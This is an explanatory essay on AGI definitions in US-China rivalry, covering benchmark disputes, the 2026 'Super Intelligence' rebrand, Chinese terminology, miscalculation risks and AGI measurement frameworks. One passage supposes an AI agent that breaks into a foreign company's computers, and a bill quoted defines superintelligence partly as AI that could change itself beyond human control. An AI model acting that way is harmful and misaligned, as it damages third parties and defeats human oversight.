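# Can rival states agree on what counts as AGI, and what could go wrong if they do not?

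## What AGI means and why rival states care

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as writing software, following a legal argument or planning a research project. The word "general" distinguishes it from older systems that did one thing, such as playing chess. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which people an AGI would have to match, on which tasks, and across how wide a range. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on automated arms production and technological risk, but it drew little notice for years. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested the same term as a book title in the early 2000s.

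Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or field mice. (It has nothing to do with "Super Intelligence", which since September 2026 has been the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind.)

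Many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains in Musser's article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. How general a system is and how good it is are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models, the programs behind chatbots, could attempt almost anything but were barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas thinks those early models already counted as AGI.

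### How "human-level" depends on the test

Whether an AI system is "human-level" depends on which people it is compared with, on which tasks, and under what conditions. A result from September 2026 shows how much these choices matter. The ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the foundation built. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. The tasks in this one are puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. On its launch page, OpenAI quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt, who said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

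For this comparison, the foundation tested 458 members of the general public in San Francisco. It first compared AI with the second-best person on each level, then switched to the median because a single lucky run could distort the standard, as ARC Prize explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The median covers only people who completed the level. In the foundation's table for 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. Astra was therefore compared with a typical successful player, who is better than a typical player.

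The tasks are also narrow. The ARC Prize Foundation itself notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most paid work.

The test conditions mattered most. A model runs inside a harness, the software that determines what tools it can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's minimal harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's earlier reasoning. The finding that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels also comes from this second harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra scored 96.7% there even with its reasoning effort set to "none". One government could cite the higher score as proof of human parity, and a rival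 could cite the lower score from the same table as evidence against it. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote of the results that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of expert work, but they remain unreliable in ways that a competent professional is not. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) collects OpenAI's figures, which show Astra scoring 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using an ordinary computer. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says a stronger, unreleased model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer can check. But Huxiu puts Astra's unaided working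 time at 12 hours for a 50% success rate, and at only 70 minutes for an 80% success rate.

People who know this record well disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thinks "we're there". The AGI Society, a researchers' association, pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test, and added that no generally accepted test exists. Musser reports that Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI long before the companies did, finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself and that it lacks a creative spark.

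### What governments hope for and what they fear

Governments care what counts as AGI because many officials and analysts expect the first country to build it to gain large and lasting advantages.

Some of the expected gains are economic and military. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that the country that leads in technologies with a first-mover advantage will tip the balance of power and reap benefits "far into the 21st century". It cites an estimate that AI of all kinds could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Some analysts worry that very advanced AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that fairly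 ordinary countermeasures, such as decoys and randomised movements, would defeat these attempts.

The scientific hope rests on a feedback loop in which AI that can do AI research helps to build better AI, which does the research better still. Some writers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast as before. Nobody has observed such a jump, and sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

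Even a successful AGI project might bring less power than its backers imagine. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and influence by applying it to particular tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this would sometimes fail. This seems right, but it may not reassure anyone much, since a government that waits to see whether AGI brings dominance may by then have lost to a rival.

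That fear is easy to find in the United States. The AI company Anthropic has described a future in which Chinese firms match or overtake American ones, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models automate mass repression. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, companies with something to gain helped spread this way of thinking, and the idea of a race to AGI came from a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations around the Biden administration.

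It is much less clear whether China is running the same race. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Experts at an event reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also warned against picturing a simple, symmetric race, because China currently puts more weight on spreading AI through its existing industries.

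### The call for a "Manhattan Project-like program"

The best-known official expression of the American fear dates from November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. The commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security, can only make recommendations. All 12 members approved the 2024 report. The *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) lists AGI first among the commission's ten most important recommendations. It asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The program would include long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top defence-priority rating (a "DX rating") for the goods it needed.

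The Commission defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed human abilities in every cognitive field and that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are two different standards. A system could equal a good professional in every field and still lose to the best mathematician at mathematics, meeting the first standard but not the second. The second comes close to what others call superintelligence. The wording specifies the people (the sharpest) and the tasks (all of them) but gives no conditions for the comparison, so it is not an operational definition, meaning one stated as a test or measurement that different people can apply and then compare verdicts. An official could not use it to tell when the American programme or a Chinese one had succeeded.

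Some critics consider this bar too high. Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in the journal *Nature* in early 2026 that AGI already exists. According to a summary by EuroZprávy.cz, *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců*, they argue that Einstein and Marie Curie would not have had general intelligence if it required expertise in every field, and that it does not require superiority to humanity in every respect. By their standard, the United States reached the goal of its proposed crash programme before any vote in Congress, although it has not done so by the commission's definition.

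The commission still kept its wording. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper written for the commission, repeated that wording and contrasted it with the Chinese term for "general AI". Luong says the Chinese term has more to do with broad usefulness in industry than with rivalling the human mind.

The commission's case for urgency did not depend much on knowing where China stood, either. The chapter's key findings discuss AI in general, and its pages on chips and computing power do not mention AGI. When Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners a few months later, one of them, Michael Kuiken, said he had told his colleagues to assume "that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them in time. This makes sense if coming second would be a disaster. But an official who assumes this will discount any evidence that China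 is behind or is aiming at something else.

### How a wrong belief could lead to conflict

A miscalculation is a decision based on a wrong belief about a rival's capabilities, intentions or likely response. With AGI, a state could overreact to a false alarm, or fail to act on a true one because people dispute the signs.

Miscalculation is more likely in a security dilemma, where steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose Congress funded a crash AGI programme purely out of fear of falling behind. Officials in Beijing could reasonably see it as a bid for dominance and start their own programme, which would confirm the original fear in Washington. Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the world is enough to start such a spiral.

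The most extreme response is a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack is aimed at a rival who is about to strike. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Fear that a rival would soon use AGI to disarm a nuclear power might provoke an attack, even if AGI could never do that. CNAS recommends that American officials run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that they prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

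Leaders' beliefs about a rival's progress will depend on indicators, which are observable signs such as a test score or a large data centre. These are weaker evidence than the missiles and aircraft of earlier rivalries, which analysts could at least count.

Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, is harder still. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets.

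### Two separate questions

Whether rival states can agree on a definition of AGI is a separate question from whether the lack of one makes conflict between them more likely. A person can answer yes to either without answering yes to the other.

Rival states would probably find it easier to agree on a definition of AGI than on whether a particular system meets it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, each author could define AGI as they liked, but the editors found that most definitions had the same core: a system that performs valuable or important tasks at or beyond human level, across a general range, with some autonomy. Two governments that accepted this definition might still disagree completely about a given system, as people did over Astra, even though its scores were public. A secret system in a rival's laboratory would be far harder to judge. CNAS also allows that AGI might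 emerge gradually and out of sight, so there may be no single moment when states could agree that it had arrived.

Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states do not know what their rivals have. If she is right, a shared definition may be out of reach, and its absence could be dangerous because it leaves states less sure of their rivals' capabilities. Miles Brundage sees the danger in the speed of the competition, which pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. If Brundage is right, governments could agree on a definition quite soon and still benefit little, because states that agree on what counts as AGI can race just as hard to build it. A clear definition might even make matters worse by giving a state that was considering a preventive attack a deadline.

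## What the American and Chinese governments mean by AGI and superintelligence

Neither government mentioned AGI in its published list of results from the summit that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held in Washington in September 2026. The two sides did discuss what to call AI in general, but they ended up using different names for it. The Americans chose "super intelligence", a term that already had another meaning. The dispute is a recent, well-documented case of the two governments trying to agree on a word.

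### The September 2026 summit

Trump proposed the new name on 22 September in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He also wanted other countries to adopt the name, according to *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

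By then, American and Chinese officials had already begun talks that covered AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in May that their governments would hold such talks. The two countries' trade teams then set up an AI dialogue under Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and held its first session. China's commerce ministry dates the trade teams' talks to 20–23 September, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The arrangement therefore came before the new name and did not depend on it.

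The White House published its account of the summit late on Friday, 25 September, in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today, an Oklahoma news site, republished the text as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list on Saturday in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two accounts compare as follows.

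| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies" | No item |
| Talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
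| Emergency contact | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The relationship as a whole | "strategic stability on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | The same words |

The two governments' sentences about the talks and the channel are almost identical except for the name of the technology. This suggests that officials negotiated a common text and each government then put in its own term.

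It is doubtful that Xi agreed to the American term. After the talks, Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" it, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, which noted that China neither confirmed nor denied this. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked by reporters on 26 September, said that China respects the American choice of term and that the parties could talk more "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). China would not need to seek consensus on the term if it had already accepted it.

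The Chinese original, Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The spokesperson said that China respects the American side's *tifa*, or way of putting things, and in the same answer called the technology *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. The following Monday, the commerce ministry still referred to an "AI dialogue". Xi may have said something friendly at the meeting that the White House reported as agreement. Or he may have agreed privately, but if so, his officials have not acted on it.

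Beijing replied politely, without giving anything up. The leaders' statements about the technology differed more than the two names did. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control".

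### An order that changed the label and left the law alone

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting, according to the text quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

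The order defines SI as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence. That law, which appears in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system perceives its surroundings, automatically builds a model from what it perceives, and uses the model to work out options. The definition doesn't depend on how capable the system is, so a program that recommends films and a superintelligence would probably both qualify.

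Lawyers at the firm Wiley likewise conclude in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes the government's terminology but not the range of technologies covered by federal law. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The lawyers warn of problems if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, international industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

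The order's definition makes SI and AI the same thing, but its preamble suggests that SI is a stage that comes after AI. According to the preamble, today's most advanced systems represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

The official meaning could still change. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI. He also had to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. On 6 December Giella was still explaining SI using the definition borrowed from the old law.

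The government uses the term inconsistently. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its programme on AI supply chains, a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but Giella found "AI" four times further down the page. Half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" still have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Trump wants the term used outside government too, and said in November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make it mandatory. A binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

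### What a promise about "SI" would cover

The executive order came four days after the White House's fact sheet, so "super intelligence" had no official American definition at the time of the summit. The White House had tied the term only to "the applicable emerging technologies", which it did not list.

At least one news outlet misread the result. Gândul's *Ce a obținut SUA în urma întâlnirii dintre Donald Trump și Xi*, a Romanian report on the summit, reported that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" for certain new technologies that go beyond current AI systems. It then described the dialogue and the incident channel as concerning "these technologies". Readers would have concluded that the channel covered only systems more advanced than any in use, not ordinary chatbots.

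This mistake was easy to make. In English, the government's "Super Intelligence" differs from the "superintelligence" that researchers worry about only by a space and two capital letters, and the headline of Giella's article conflates the two. Chinese has no capital letters, and Chinese reports translate the American label as *chaoji zhineng*, which is also the Chinese title of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

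Suppose Washington and Beijing promised to tell each other about every serious "SI incident". If SI means all AI, the promise covers both a hospital scheduling program that fails and a laboratory's AI agent that breaks into a foreign company's computers. Officials would have to argue about what counts as "serious". If SI means only systems far beyond human ability, a government could stay silent about the break-in because the agent was not superintelligent. It could not report any incident without announcing that it had built a superintelligence, and few governments would want to do that if they feared a preventive attack.

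For now, the broad meaning of SI has much better support. The executive order equates SI with AI, and the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents", so the two governments use different words for roughly the same thing. If Congress later adopted a narrower definition of SI, American officials could argue that their side of the arrangement covered less than before, even though the Chinese text still covered all AI and neither government had renegotiated the terms.

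Some members of Congress already prefer a narrower meaning. Giella reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, said that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model "that is close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". If he is right, two branches of the American government will define "SI" differently, and Chinese negotiators will have to ask which definition the Americans are using.

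A precise definition of superintelligence would not remove all the uncertainty. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other.

### AGI and superintelligence in American law and bills

The statute behind the executive order defines AI without distinguishing levels of it. Other American texts single out more advanced systems but set different thresholds for them. The congressional commission that called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" defined AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI.

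Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most fields, and might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. Matching people in most fields is roughly what many researchers call AGI. So the commission's "AGI" would have to be more capable than the bill's "superintelligence", although nearly everyone else ranks superintelligence above AGI. The bill's definition is also hard to apply because it doesn't specify which people and tasks to use in the comparison.

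In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their ban targeted one type of AI, but a week later the executive order made "Super Intelligence" the official label for all AI. Federal officials who follow the order would have to use the same term for the technology the proposal would ban, which may not exist yet, and for systems that recommend films.

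### The Chinese term for AGI

Chinese officials normally use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* for AGI. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means "in general use" or "all-purpose". The phrase can therefore mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which has many uses but need not match human performance in any of them. Chinese writers on the European Union's AI Act have used it for the act's "general-purpose AI models", which include the models behind ordinary chatbots.

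Translation can change what a Chinese policy seems to be about. In April 2023 the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can be translated as "AGI", which would suggest that China's leaders endorsed the goal of matching the human mind, or as "general-purpose AI", which would suggest that they were responding to ChatGPT's release five months earlier and wanted China to have good language models too.

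Officials' next steps fit the modest translation better. In May 2023 the Beijing city government issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, covering computing power, training data and the use of large models in fields such as medicine and public services. This agrees with Luong's reading that the term is mainly about usefulness in industry.

The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the wording alone cannot show which one a policy is meant to pursue. A laboratory that receives chips and data under a plan for general-purpose AI can use them to pursue AGI, since both need much the same equipment. Analysts in Washington would exaggerate China's ambitions if they counted every use of the phrase as a sign of an AGI programme. But if they always translated it as "general-purpose AI", they might miss a change in policy, because the Chinese government could change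 its aim without changing the wording.

### Whether China is pursuing AGI

Because the official vocabulary is ambiguous, analysts have to judge China's aims from what its government and companies do. CNAS considered four interpretations of the evidence and concluded that China's approach is "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. It also thinks AGI may never become the guiding goal in China that it is in Silicon Valley.

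Part of the confusion comes from treating China as a single actor. Some Chinese companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that it was the final goal and that AGI was only a starting point. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published a month earlier, is mostly about getting people and firms to use AI. One target is for more than 70% of the relevant users to adopt AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. American officials could therefore disagree about whether there is a race, depending on whether they quote Wu or the plan.

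The September arrangement also looks more like the work of governments managing a commercial technology than of governments close to having a decisive weapon. According to the commerce ministry's statement, the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks and is run by the officials who negotiate tariffs. CNAS recommends that American diplomats put AGI's possible emergence on the agenda in AI talks with China, but the published descriptions of the dialogue mention only "risks and benefits".

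This evidence supports the critics who say that the race to AGI is largely an American idea, as Transformer's account of its origins suggests. It does less to rule out a secret Chinese programme, since a government would be unlikely to disclose one in a five-year plan or a summit communiqué. But a lack of evidence for such a programme is no reason to believe it exists. On the public record, the Chinese state wants very capable AI, puts most of its visible effort into spreading it through the economy, and has not committed to building AGI first. A crash programme in the United States or a breakthrough by a Chinese company could change that.

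### "Strategic stability" and the uses of vagueness

The two governments have also done the opposite, using the same phrase but differing over what it means. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). It originated with Xi, according to *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*, an analysis by the advisory firm The Asia Group.

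In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu compares the two governments' accounts of the Beijing meeting. She writes that in Washington, "strategic stability" often means reducing the risk of conflict between rival powers. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, used the term much more broadly, to include keeping competition within "proper limits", accepting each country's path of development and respecting China's "core interests". Taiwan is central to those interests. Xi called it the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. The White House's fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

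Liu describes the result as "a mutually useful ambiguity". Trump could present trade deals to American voters, and Xi could say that the United States had accepted a Chinese framework for the relationship. The vagueness also let the two sides set up regular boards on trade and investment without first settling their larger disputes, and Liu thinks such regular contact can reduce miscalculation. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. Four months later, though, the two countries had an AI dialogue and a plan for an incident channel. The shared phrase did not prevent these steps, but it may not have caused them.

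Each side may come to believe that the other has broken its word. If the United States sold a large package of weapons to Taiwan, officials in Beijing could see this as a breach of "strategic stability", while officials in Washington, who thought they had promised only to keep lines of communication open, could see the Chinese reaction as unprovoked. In September both governments added "respect" to "fairness and reciprocity" as a basis of the relationship. That brought the shared text closer to the Chinese interpretation, in which respect for core interests is a condition of stability, but did not make the meaning of "strategic stability" any clearer.

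The disagreement over "SI" and "AI" is less likely to mislead negotiators, because anyone who compares the two lists can see that the terms differ and ask what the difference is. When both sides use the same term, such as "strategic stability" or, one day, "AGI", they may not think to ask whether they mean the same thing by it.

How precisely the two governments need to define these terms also depends on how they use them. The name of a dialogue can be vague because the participants can clarify what they mean at later meetings. But a phrase that determines when one government must warn another has to be clear the first time it is used, because officials may have only minutes to decide, possibly through an interpreter, whether an event is one they promised to report.

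## The view that AGI can be defined and measured

Governments can sometimes avoid arguing over a word by agreeing on a measurement. Drink-driving laws, for example, set a limit for alcohol in the blood, so the police and the driver don't have to agree on what it means to be drunk. Some researchers think AGI could be defined in a similar way, by a score that officials in any country could look up.

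### A test built from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete attempt so far to define and measure AGI. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the theory of intelligence behind the paper's test. The paper defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. This bar is far lower than the congressional commission's because it compares AI with one educated person rather than with the combined knowledge of all educated people.

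The test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Researchers gave many mental tests to large numbers of people and looked for scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating a list of digits also tend to be good at reversing one, both tasks probably draw on the same underlying ability, in this case working memory. Over more than a century, this kind of work produced a three-layer model, with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this model, openly or implicitly.

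McGrew's version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six, mostly physical or sensory ones such as smell, touch and movement, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain counts for 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. The table gives a sample task for each domain and the points out of ten that two OpenAI models earned.

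| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems ranging from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
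| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
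| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence, and for each of the three kinds of long-term memory storage.

This test appeals to rival governments mainly because the theory behind it predates their rivalry. Psychologists developed the theory to describe people, so neither Washington nor Beijing could complain that the other had designed it to favour its own models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, adds that fixing the ten domains in advance prevents a system from passing on its strongest domains alone. Anyone who wanted to drop a domain after seeing the results would have to revise the definition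 openly.

But only the theory has this independent origin. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves chose how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight each domain. Their sample questions are in English, and English usage is worth 3 of the 100 points. The history questions cover European, American, world and art history. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are not culturally neutral, and a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to object. No author lists an affiliation in mainland China, although two work at universities in Hong Kong.

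The grading is also loose. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and the paper allows for different people reaching different scores. This flexibility should help the definition outlast ordinary benchmarks, which quickly become outdated, but two governments that distrust each other would probably grade the same model differently.

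The pass mark is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested domain, and many college graduates would presumably fail.

The scores also need regular updates. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, with no score for any 2026 model or any Chinese model.

### How a total can hide a weakness

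Suppose one hypothetical system earns all 10 points in nine of the ten domains but none in long-term memory storage, while another earns 9 points in every domain. Both score 90%, but the first would forget every conversation despite its brilliance elsewhere. A treaty that set the threshold for AGI at a total of 90% would count both as AGI. If it also required at least 8 points in each domain, only the second would qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a 90% system with "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains along with the total.

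The total score more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the lowest domain score stayed at zero. If these had been a rival's models, an official judging by the total would have reported rapid progress towards AGI, but one judging by the weakest domain would have reported none.

If a system must reach a minimum level in every ability to count as AGI, one badly designed test could determine the result, and a developer could stay below the threshold by leaving a single ability unfinished.

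The result also depends on how the test divides the mind into domains. McGrew lists long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two domains, which together count for a fifth of the score. If the test averaged the two into one domain and weighted all nine domains equally, GPT-5 would score about 61% instead of 57%. That difference is small, but it would matter to a government whose model scored just below a legal threshold.

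Researchers call such an uneven set of abilities "jagged". In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure it. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely human scores vary. They cap extreme values to keep one superhuman result from outweighing the others. By this measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles.

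The spread of these values is the model's "jaggedness index". It was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because the newer model had caught up on the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to draw conclusions from, and the paper uses them only to illustrate its method. The human comparison groups also differ, since people who enter mathematics competitions are much better at mathematics than the public. A model that was equally bad at everything would have a perfect index of zero, so the index could only supplement a required level of ability.

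### DeepMind's levels and its later tests

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a grid with no single threshold for AGI that rates how well a system performs and, separately, how general it is. A chess program can reach the top level of performance while remaining narrow. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a general system counts as "competent AGI" if it beats the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert AGI" if it beats the 90th, and superintelligent if it beats everyone. The tasks used for this comparison are non-physical and include planning and judging one's own work. In a 2025 update, DeepMind still placed AI at "emerging AGI", below "competent".

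Such a scale could be useful to governments, because they could attach a different duty to each level instead of having every duty begin when AGI arrives. But the scale did not come with tests, so two governments could agree on how every level is defined and still rate the same system differently.

DeepMind returned to this problem with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes measuring AI systems on ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would give AI systems and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate what percentage of the people each system beats on each faculty. The tasks would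 stay secret so that developers could not train on them, and an independent party would audit the tasks and results.

This makes an important improvement on the 2025 definition by comparing machines with measured human performance rather than with an imagined adult. It is less finished, however. The paper plots profiles for only three hypothetical systems, and it finds large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced that Google had launched a public contest to build the missing tests.

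Both teams started from research on the human mind and listed ten items, but the 2025 definition has a separate domain for mathematics where DeepMind's list has one for social cognition. The comparison group has also changed, from skilled adults in DeepMind's levels to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education in Burnell and colleagues' proposal. Todd defends the tougher standard of skilled adults, arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random.

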